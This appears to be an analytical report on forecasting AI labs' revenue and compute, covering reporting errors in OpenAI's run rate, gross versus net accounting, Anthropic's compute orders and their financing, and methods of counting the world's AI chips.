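All this fits stacked S-curves better than either smooth curve. Revenue surged when coding agents became useful, and its growth slowed once their heaviest users had adopted them. Revenue is still far from levelling off, since growth of 2.4 times a year is extraordinary for companies of this size. If a capable new model sped up the labs' combined growth, that would be a clear sign of a new market. So far, the better models of the summer and autumn seem mostly to have moved customers from one lab to the other.

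Anthropic was more optimistic. Investors told Reuters in October that the company still expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. To get there from $81 billion in two months, the run rate would have to grow at a pace of more than sixfold a year. But the company's stock-market filing warned in the fine print that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

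### Straight lines to the end of 2026

The AI 2027 team had faced the same choice in April. They had no confident forecast of the labs' run rates at the end of 2026. They said that extending straight lines on a graph gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but common sense seemed to them to suggest lower figures.

Epoch AI's main doubt was whether Anthropic could earn so much more than OpenAI with less compute. Anthropic would have to take chips away from research and training, or earn a much higher margin on the ones that served customers. Epoch AI thought Anthropic's growth might slow instead. It had no such doubt about demand, since by its rough calculation advertising alone could bring OpenAI $100 billion a year, and coding agents could bring in as much.

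The straight lines turned out to be fairly accurate. If Anthropic maintains its August-to-October pace, it will end the year at about $94 billion, 6% below its line. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, it will be about 17% below its line. Anthropic did pull far ahead of OpenAI despite the shortage of compute, largely by earning more from each dollar it spent on compute. A forecaster who had held Anthropic's spending-to-revenue multiple at its late 2025 level would have rejected the more accurate forecast.

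The same group also uses its August model, which links revenue to AI capabilities, to predict when AI will automate programming. The group guesses how much the leading lab will be earning when that lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, then extends the revenue trend to that amount. It also forecasts automation from the length of the tasks AI can complete and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and gives the most weight to the speedup. Revenue is easier to measure than the speedup, but nobody knows what level of revenue would mark full automation. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, for example when a lab moves chips from research to serving customers.

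## OpenAI's 70 billion and 50 billion dollar revenue figures: errors in short series

Forecasters fit their growth curves mostly to run rates from press reports, which can be badly wrong. In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later it emerged that the correct figure was about $50 billion.

### How the error arose

In mid-August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue run rate at more than $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025. On September 29, Axios reported that the run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of July and was close to $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September. AI shares fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized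 revenue is much lower*).

The reporter who wrote the September story corrected it the same day. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

News outlets disagree about who made the adjustment. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects their accounts. The Financial Times attributed the adjustment to OpenAI's investors. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that the higher figure didn't come from OpenAI. The Information's source said it was one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

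That last account suggests a simpler mistake. Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 gives $68 billion, so the investor may have applied a whole quarter's growth to a figure from the middle of the quarter.

The day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. A forecaster searching for "OpenAI $70 billion" could therefore find that figure reported both as a September run rate and as a December target.

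### Gross and net booking

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $16 and passes $84 to the lab. Under gross booking, the lab records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Under net booking, it records $84 of revenue and no expense for the provider's cut.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $84 |
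| Lab's expense for the provider's cut | $16 | – |
| Left for compute, staff and other costs | $84 | $84 |

Anthropic books these sales gross, and OpenAI books certain partner sales net. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

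The $16 comes from a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, which found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them. Those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If that share still holds, booking them net of those payments would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, and its October run rate would be $75 billion instead of $81 billion. The ratio of its third-quarter compute spending to revenue would rise from 0.58 to 0.63, even though the spending itself would not change.

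An 8% adjustment is also far too small to turn $50 billion into $70 billion. Even if OpenAI made every sale through partners that kept 16%, its gross revenue would be only about $60 billion. Sales of $25 billion through Microsoft's Azure cloud would account for the whole $20 billion gap if Microsoft kept 80% of them, as FutureSearch thought it might. But according to Dina, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of those sales around April, so it is unclear why anyone would count them as OpenAI's revenue in September.

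The misapplied growth rate therefore explains the size of the gap better than gross booking does, though nobody has published the investor's calculation. 董 reported in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, citing a Bloomberg story, that investors who tried to convert the two labs' figures to a common basis concluded they didn't have enough information.

### A month times twelve

OpenAI's recognized revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, which is $40 billion annualized. This is consistent with its higher run rate of $50 billion at the end of September. If the run rate grew steadily by 70% over the three months to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, and OpenAI would have taken in $9.7 billion in that time.

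If OpenAI had instead grown 70% to reach $70 billion, it would have taken in $13.6 billion. The quarterly result rules out $70 billion under OpenAI's own accounting, but investors didn't see that result until November 10, six weeks after the first report.

董 reported that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, half its $70 billion target for the year-end run rate. The two expectations don't fit together well. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth, but a steady rise in the run rate from $50 billion to $70 billion would bring in $14.9 billion that quarter. The $35 billion figure is rounded, but it fits a nearly flat run rate better, and the run rate was flat in October and November.

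Differences in month length can distort a run rate. A company with the same usage every day will earn 11% more in March than in February, because March has three more days. Multiplying each month's revenue by twelve makes that difference look like growth. Anthropic avoids this problem for usage charges by always annualizing 28 days of revenue.

### Vague dates

Journalists often report a run rate without stating the exact month it describes. For example, a forecaster could easily enter the August report of more than $40 billion as a figure for the end of July.

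An internal memo suggests that this would be too early. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) reports that the run rate rose by more than 20% in July. Three months of 20% growth compound to 73%, close to Friar's 70% for the quarter. At that monthly rate, OpenAI would have grown from $29 billion at the end of June to about $35 billion at the end of July and $40 billion in the second half of August. The reported figure was slightly ahead of this path, perhaps because it included the Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received.

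This changes one of the growth rates given earlier. You and Bye added OpenAI's $40 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion to get a combined run rate of $105 billion at the end of July. If OpenAI was at $35 billion, the total was $100 billion, and the labs' combined revenue grew at a pace of 2.9 times a year from August to October, not 2.4 times. Growth still slowed in the autumn, but less than it first appeared.

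### Wrong product splits

Reports on what customers are buying are even less reliable. Friar told investors in November that businesses and consumers each provided half of OpenAI's revenue (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Business revenue had doubled since the second quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20%. These percentages fit recognized revenue. Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, so the second-quarter figures would be $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers, which add up to the $6.7 billion OpenAI reported.

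But Axios had presented the doubling alongside the 70% growth in the run rate, as if both described the same measure. Reading them that way produced the higher of the two earlier estimates of business revenue, $37 billion a year. That estimate is too high, because it implies that business customers brought in $6.6 billion during the quarter, when they brought in $5 billion. The true figure at the end of September was probably somewhat above $25 billion a year, because business sales were growing faster than the rest of OpenAI's sales.

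Axios also reported that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. This is hard to reconcile with 20% growth, which would add only about $4 billion to a consumer run rate of roughly $21 billion. OpenAI's total run rate rose by at least $14 billion in 2025, so both figures can be right only if consumers provided less than 30% of that growth, even though ChatGPT subscriptions were the company's main product.

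### An error in the level

How much these errors matter depends on whether they affect the level of revenue or its growth rate. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a lab's revenue will reach some target. If the starting figure is too high by a fraction *e*, and revenue multiplies by *G* every year, the predicted date will be too early by

ln(1 + *e*) / ln *G* years.

Starting a forecast from $70 billion instead of $50 billion overstates revenue by 40%. If revenue triples every year, the forecast reaches each revenue level ln(1.4)/ln(3) ≈ 0.31 years too early, which is less than four months.

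| Yearly growth factor | How early the forecast is |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months |
| 2 | 5.8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 months |
| 5 | 2.5 months |

An error in the starting revenue figure shifts the projected date less when growth is fast, because revenue soon makes up the difference, and more as growth slows.

Forecasts of how much compute a lab can afford on a fixed date don't benefit in this way, and stay 40% too high however fast revenue grows. In the first section's example, a lab with $50 billion of revenue could afford 12 million H100-equivalents in three years. Starting from $70 billion would raise that forecast to 16.8 million.

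### An error in the slope

Errors in the growth rate get worse with time. With revenue figures *R₁* and *R₂* taken *d* years apart, the estimated yearly growth factor is

*G* = (*R₂* / *R₁*)^(1/*d*)

If revenue doubles in six months, *d* is 0.5 and *G* is 2² = 4. Squaring the ratio of the two figures also squares any error in it.

Suppose each figure has an independent error with a standard deviation *s* of 15%, and the figures are *d* = 0.5 years apart. In logarithms, the error in the yearly growth rate has a standard deviation of *s* × √2 / *d*, which is 0.15 × 1.41 / 0.5 = 0.42. Since *e*^0.42 is about 1.53, an apparent quadrupling every year means the true growth factor is probably between 4/1.53 = 2.6 and 4 × 1.53 = 6.1, though about a third of the time it would be outside that range. Aschenbrenner's 2024 extrapolation used two reports spaced like this.

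The next table repeats the calculation for other intervals. The last column shows how many times larger revenue would be after two more years. A growth factor of exactly 4 gives 16.

| Time between the two figures | Yearly growth factor | Revenue after two more years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 to 9.3 | 2.9 to 87 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 to 6.1 | 6.8 to 37 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 to 4.9 | 10 to 24 times |
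| 2 years | 3.6 to 4.4 | 13 to 20 times |

If compute spending stays at a fixed multiple of revenue, a compute forecast has the same range. The real uncertainty is a little larger, because overestimating the latest figure raises both the estimated growth rate and the forecast's starting level.

Collecting more figures within the same six months helps little. Seven monthly run rates with independent errors of the same size would narrow the range only from 2.6–6.1 to 2.8–5.6.

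An error that changes every figure by the same percentage does not affect the growth rate, because the percentage cancels when one figure is divided by another. This would be true of gross booking if it raised all of Anthropic's figures by the same percentage. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, quoted by 董, made a similar point about the two labs, saying that either method is acceptable if a company applies it consistently. Combining figures that count different things, however, can distort a forecaster's growth rate.

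### Joining figures that don't match

A forecaster comparing the August and September reports would have seen OpenAI's run rate rise 75%, from $40 billion to $70 billion. With the corrected figure of $50 billion, the increase is 25%. That still isn't a fair comparison, because the $40 billion included the old Azure revenue and came from the middle of the quarter. The best like-for-like figure is Friar's 70%, which covers a longer period.

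| Figures compared | Months apart | Growth | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (dated to end of July) and $70 billion | 2 | 75% | 29× |
| $40 billion (dated to end of July) and $50 billion | 2 | 25% | 3.8× |
| $40 billion (dated to mid-August) and $50 billion | 1.5 | 25% | 6.0× |
| End of June to end of September, from Friar's 70% | 3 | 70% | 8.4× |
| End of September to end of November | 2 | 0% | 1.0× |

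The mismatched figures gave an absurd growth rate of 29 times a year, but the best available figure, 8.4 times a year, was also a poor forecast. At that rate, OpenAI's run rate would have reached about $71 billion by the end of November. Even with correct data, a forecaster has to decide whether growth from three unusual months will continue.

### Remedies

The simplest way to reduce errors in the growth rate is to look at a longer period. From the end of June to the end of November, OpenAI's run rate grew 3.6 times a year, which is much closer to its long-run trend than its growth in either the summer or the autumn. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. But long periods hide recent changes, so a forecaster who looked only at year-on-year growth would not notice for months that OpenAI's revenue had stopped rising.

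You and Bye instead combined the two labs, so that customers moving from one to the other wouldn't look like growth. This also makes a mistake about either lab proportionally smaller. With the wrong OpenAI figure, the combined run rate at the end of September would have been $141 billion instead of $121 billion, an error of 17%, compared with 40% for OpenAI alone. But the mistake would still have raised the annualized growth from two months earlier, when the combined run rate was $105 billion, from 2.3 to 5.9 times per year.

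The sum also mixes OpenAI's net revenue with Anthropic's gross revenue, so a customer switching between the two companies can still change it. If a customer stops spending $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure and spends it on Claude through Amazon instead, Anthropic's revenue rises by $100 and OpenAI's falls by its share of the Azure sale, which has been zero since April. Combined revenue rises even though the customer spends no more on AI.

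Putting both labs on the same accounting basis would fix this. Gross revenue is better for measuring how much customers are willing to pay, while net revenue is better for forecasting compute, because a lab can't spend the cloud provider's cut on chips. Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's net revenue from the 16% figure, but they don't know enough about OpenAI's partner sales to estimate its gross revenue. The difference may soon matter more, because Friar expects distribution deals with other cloud providers to be a powerful source of growth in 2027, according to 杨. If OpenAI books those sales net, its reported revenue will grow more slowly than customer spending on its models.

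### What Anthropic's filing settles

Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaces leaks with figures that the company is legally responsible for. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, according to Dina, and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but the quarterly accounts normally don't have to be.

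The filing also closely matches earlier reports of Anthropic's revenue and run rate. In October, KSL gave Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.5 billion, within 1% of the filed figure. The press had put its run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, and later figures imply $71 billion at the end of September. If the run rate averaged about $60 billion in July, the company should have booked around $16.3 billion in the quarter, 4% less than it did. Anthropic's rapid growth was therefore not a product of how it calculated its run rate.

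Anthropic's $81 billion run rate for October is the latest number and the most useful to forecasters, but it is much less certain because no outsider has verified it. The company's fourth-quarter revenue will be the first real test. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, so forecasters still depend on what investors and anonymous sources tell reporters about its revenue.

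## Anthropic's compute orders: the delay between revenue and working chips

Even with accurate revenue figures, a lab has to order computing capacity long before it knows how much it will need. Anthropic planned for its revenue to grow at most tenfold in 2026. Revenue tripled in the first three months, faster than it had planned for, and the company ran short of chips. By November it had signed compute commitments worth $900.9 billion.

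### A plan for tenfold growth

Anthropic's run rate was below $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025. Anthropic (2025) said it would build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a data center company, and that sites would open throughout 2026.

A month later, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic planned its compute orders around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Growth would be faster than that about nine times in ten, but Anthropic wanted to be able to pay its bills even if growth was slower.

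In February 2026 Amodei described the risk of ordering compute ahead of revenue to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, so it would reach $1 trillion in two more years at that rate. Data centers take "a year or two" to build and reserve, so Anthropic would have to order soon to have enough compute by the end of 2027. An order to match that revenue, at $1 trillion a year for five years, would commit the company to spending $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

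He therefore ordered less. He thought Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for "the full 10x a year".

### How far an order can miss

Suppose a lab with revenue *R₀* expects it to grow by a factor of *g*ₑ each year and orders capacity *L* years ahead. It orders enough to support revenue of *R₀* × *g*ₑ^*L*. If demand actually grows by a factor of *g*ₐ, customers will want to spend *R₀* × *g*ₐ^*L* when the capacity arrives. The ratio of demand to capacity is then

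(*g*ₐ / *g*ₑ)^*L*

With a lead time of 1.5 years, a lab that expects revenue to triple each year orders enough chips to support 5.2 times its current revenue. If demand grows sevenfold a year, it will be 18.5 times today's level when the chips arrive, or 3.6 times what the lab can serve. If demand doesn't grow, the lab will have 5.2 times the capacity it needs.

The table shows how these errors depend on lead time, again for a lab that expects to triple its revenue each year.

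| Lead time | Demand divided by capacity, if demand grows 7× a year | Capacity divided by demand, if demand is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 years | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 9.0 |

In Amodei's example, a lab orders compute two years ahead, expecting its revenue to grow tenfold a year. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead, the lab will have (5/10)², or a quarter, of the revenue it expected. It would earn $250 billion a year and owe $1 trillion.

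Amodei also gave Patel simplified figures in which $50 billion of compute for serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. On those figures, each missing dollar of compute costs the lab $2 of profit, while each unused dollar wastes $1. A lab that cared only about its average profit would therefore order enough to meet demand in two cases out of three. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy papers before knowing how many will sell. Planning near the 10th percentile makes sense only if ordering too much would do far more damage than wasting money, such as bankrupting the company.

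Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described the same risk in May on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026). "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," he said, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. A company that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind other labs.

Krishna Rao looks at scenarios over one to two years and calls their range a "cone of uncertainty", because small differences in monthly growth compound. Revenue that grows 10% a month is 5.6 times as high after 18 months, while at 15% a month it is 12.4 times as high. Rao wanted enough compute for outcomes near the top of the range. That goal sounds bolder than Amodei's 10th percentile, but Rao was speaking after revenue had tripled.

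### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $10 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue by 81 in a year, which matches the 80-fold annual pace that Amodei described at the company's developer conference in May. The headline *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly presents this annual pace as one quarter's growth, which would have put revenue at about $800 billion.

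VentureBeat quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had tried to plan "for a world of 10x growth per year". A longer quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* shows that tenfold was the most growth it had planned for. After three months of growth at that pace, its run rate would have been about $18 billion at the end of March, but it was actually 1.7 times that. Anthropic hadn't bought enough compute even for tenfold growth, so its shortage may have been worse than this gap suggests.

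Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Anthropic also began charging more customers by usage. But the shortage didn't cause every problem that spring. Some customers canceled subscriptions because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less reliable, and Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance to three software bugs.

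On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had bought xAI in February. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the deal would provide more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for most paid plans that day and removed the peak-hour restriction for individual subscribers. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributed the higher limits to this and other recent deals.

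Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for extra capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, with a lower fee for the first two months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, half of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of March.

Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, which limits Anthropic's losses if demand falls but also lets a competitor take back the chips. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX from May to October 2026, including this one, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

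A lab can't rely on finding spare capacity every time it underestimates demand. Krishna Rao expected that compute available at short notice would make up a smaller share of Anthropic's supply as the company grows. Colossus 1 was available within weeks only because xAI had ordered the chips and built the data center years earlier.

### From order to working chips

The lead time for a new data center depends on four stages.

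| Stage | Approximate duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 year | Aschenbrenner's estimate in 2024 |
| Building | 2 to 13 months | Anthropic's schedule for the Fluidstack sites |
| Power | 2 years for a new gas plant | Aschenbrenner's estimate in 2024 |
| Installation | A few weeks to a few months | Typical range for a finished building |

The building figure measures the time from Anthropic's announcement to the planned openings. It is short partly because developers already had sites with power connections and permits. Epoch AI points out that such a site is much more valuable than empty land, and that using several developers let Anthropic add capacity in parallel.

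If a company starts the first three stages together, only the slowest one matters:

*L* = max(chips, building, power) + installation

A lab that needs a new power plant waits a little over two years for working chips. If power is already available, the wait is 13 to 16 months, because chips and buildings take about a year. Amodei's "year or two" is close to this range.

The wait varies across Anthropic's contracts. VKTR, a technology news site, gives the delivery dates for Amazon and for Google and Broadcom. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the dates for Microsoft and for Google's later chips.

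| Supplier | Order date | What Anthropic gets | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | May 2026 | Over 300 megawatts | Less than a month |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt of up to 5 | About 8 months |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion of capacity | 12 months |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | 9 to 20 months |
| Google, later chips | By October 2026 | $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity | 1 to 5 years |

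These are planned dates, and some suppliers may miss them. In late October, just before its contract with Anthropic was due to begin, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic can cancel any part of that contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Canceling would save Anthropic the money, but it would still be short of compute.

A lab can add some compute within a month if another company has chips to spare, but it has to order most of its compute a year or more ahead. A forecaster should therefore use more than one lead time for a lab's capacity.

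### Who lends and who guarantees

Anthropic couldn't have paid for its $50 billion plan from revenue. The loans that Epoch AI traced to the plan are of two kinds.

| | Chips | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Borrower | AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal | Separate companies for five sites |
| What the money buys | Over 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems | 1.43 gigawatts of data center capacity |
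| Who pays the borrower | Anthropic | Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic |
| Guarantor | Broadcom | Google |

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending for the chips, joined by Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money as the systems arrive, in about 16 installments of roughly $2.2 billion over a little more than a year. This keeps the debt close to the value of the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

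If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. Broadcom then covers what the borrower still owes on the $30 billion it guarantees, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Lenders to the data centers take a different risk, because they provided the money before construction began. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest and promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building once the building is ready, under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return for this promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

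These loans let Anthropic order compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. Buying the chips outright would have cost almost four times its annual revenue in November 2025. At an assumed average interest rate of 6%, repaying $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years costs about $8.2 billion a year. That is about 90% of Anthropic's annual revenue in November 2025, but a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. Most of the payments come after the chips start working, which gives revenue time to grow.

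The loans don't remove the risk that revenue will fall short. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at $9 billion, the company would have had to raise money from investors to pay for the chips, or Broadcom and the lenders would have taken the loss.

Epoch AI concluded that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that lenders agreed to much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. They also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee.

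But this is only one case, and both guarantors gain when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A general fall in demand for AI would reduce Broadcom's chip sales just as its guarantees came due. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several labs through 2028. At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, that could require nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom may not be able to guarantee most of that.

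### From $50 billion to $900.9 billion

Anthropic ordered far more compute after its revenue surged. In September, The Information reported that Anthropic had signed $517 billion in compute deals in 11 months (*How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*). Forlini put the commitments in Anthropic's October 26 stock-market filing at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn included chip leases and counted up to $750 billion in the same filing (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Amended filings raised the total to $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10.

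The total for Anthropic's orders published a week after Forlini's is about 60% higher, but some of that increase comes from counting leases.

Order dates are also easy to get wrong. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025. But Sean dates the Google contract to March 2026 and the Amazon contract to April, and the two contracts' minimum payments total $231.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion at the end of December and $30 billion at the end of March. Using the December date would make Anthropic seem willing to commit over three times as much per dollar of revenue as it was.

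Anthropic has little room to reduce these payments. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can't cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon seriously breaches it.

The next table spreads the $900.9 billion over time, assuming even payments within each period. The last column gives the revenue Anthropic would need if it spent 58% of that revenue on compute, as in the third quarter of 2026.

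| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion | $52 billion |

Anthropic would earn about $120 billion in the first period if its run rate kept growing at its August-to-October pace. After that, revenue growth of less than 30% a year would cover the average payments through 2030. Anthropic could therefore pay the total, which is very large relative to an $81 billion run rate, with much slower growth than in early 2026. If growth stays fast, Anthropic will have to order much more, as Mowshowitz also expects.

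The commitments would still be dangerous if revenue stopped growing. Anthropic's other costs were about 31% of revenue in the third quarter, or roughly $21 billion a year, based on an adjusted operating margin of 11%. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments. That money would run out in late 2029 if revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and other costs didn't change, or in the summer of 2028 if revenue fell by half. Neither estimate includes money from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

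Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, its contracts for future sales were worth about $10.8 billion, or 15% of the compute payments it owes in the year after September. Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum amount for several years, which makes its revenue safer but reduces what it earns from each sale.

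### Did the shortage hold revenue down?

When a lab runs out of capacity, supply limits its revenue, and customers may want more than it can sell. A forecaster who uses that revenue to measure demand will underestimate demand growth during the shortage and overestimate it afterward.

Suppose demand starts at $30 billion a year and quadruples every year, but for the first six months a lab has only enough chips to supply $35 billion a year. Then enough new chips arrive to meet all demand, and nine months from the start, revenue is running at $85 billion a year. Revenue grows at an annual rate of 1.4 times during the shortage and 35 times over the next three months, although demand grows at the same rate throughout.

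Krishna Rao, one of Anthropic's leaders, said in May that every use of compute in the company was constrained, and that it could quickly put a large new supply to work. Anthropic limited usage and paid more for scarce capacity. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a lab short of compute has to do one of these things or delay new customers.

But a lab can also take chips away from research. The table extends Amodei's simplified example, in which a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and every dollar used to serve customers brings in $3. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

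| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Compute spending divided by revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | 1.11 | −10 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 0.48 | 110 |

The lab orders the same amount of compute in every row, so its spending-to-revenue multiple depends entirely on how much customers buy. Amodei concluded that labs profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. Anthropic's multiple fell from about 1.5 in late 2025 to 0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, as we would expect if demand far exceeded its plans. A forecaster who treats 0.48 as the company's chosen level of spending may be assuming that a compute shortage will continue.

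Anthropic could have moved some compute from research to customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research. The $9.7 billion may instead be the total compute bill, which would fit better with the second-quarter bill of $5.6 billion. Even then, research used about three times as much compute as serving customers did.

Krishna Rao said Anthropic wouldn't reduce compute for model development below a certain level, even if that made it harder to serve customers. He also estimated that the compute its employees use could bring in billions of dollars in revenue. So the compute shortage limited sales partly because Anthropic chose to protect its research.

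The company also earned about six times as much revenue per dollar spent on serving customers as it had a year earlier. That spending rose 135% while revenue rose 1,300%. Better efficiency, higher prices or fuller use of the chips could all have contributed.

Nobody has published how much revenue Anthropic lost. OpenAI's revenue run rate was just over $25 billion in February and $24 billion in April, which suggests that not many of the customers Anthropic turned away went there. They may have waited, used less or gone to other providers, or Anthropic may have turned away fewer customers than the complaints suggested.

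By the third quarter, capacity was probably no longer the main limit on Anthropic's growth. Its compute bill rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose only 47%. If customers had still been waiting for capacity, sales should have surged when the new chips came online. Anthropic also cut prices and offered discounts, and a company has little reason to do that when it can't meet existing demand. This supports Mowshowitz's view that competition slowed Anthropic's growth.

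Forecasters should therefore treat Anthropic's run rates from about March to May 2026 as a minimum for demand. The third-quarter figures are a better measure of what customers wanted to buy at Anthropic's prices.

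## Two estimates of a lab's compute: share of world chips and what revenue pays for

Forecasters can also estimate a lab's compute without using its revenue, by counting the world's AI chips and working out what share the lab uses. This is a top-down estimate, while a bottom-up estimate starts from the lab's own revenue, funding and contracts. In 2026 Epoch AI published enough data to try both methods on the same labs. The two estimates agree closely on OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but they can differ by a factor of four for the end of 2027.

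### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales mostly from the accounts of the companies that sell them, because nobody keeps a register of the chips. It divides a company's AI chip revenue by the average chip price, which it takes from press and analyst reports. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI then converts each chip into H100-equivalents, by comparing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, counts as 2.53 H100s.

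By this count, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or waiting to be installed. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, and if they take two, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But chipmakers may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chip, well before it reaches a data center.

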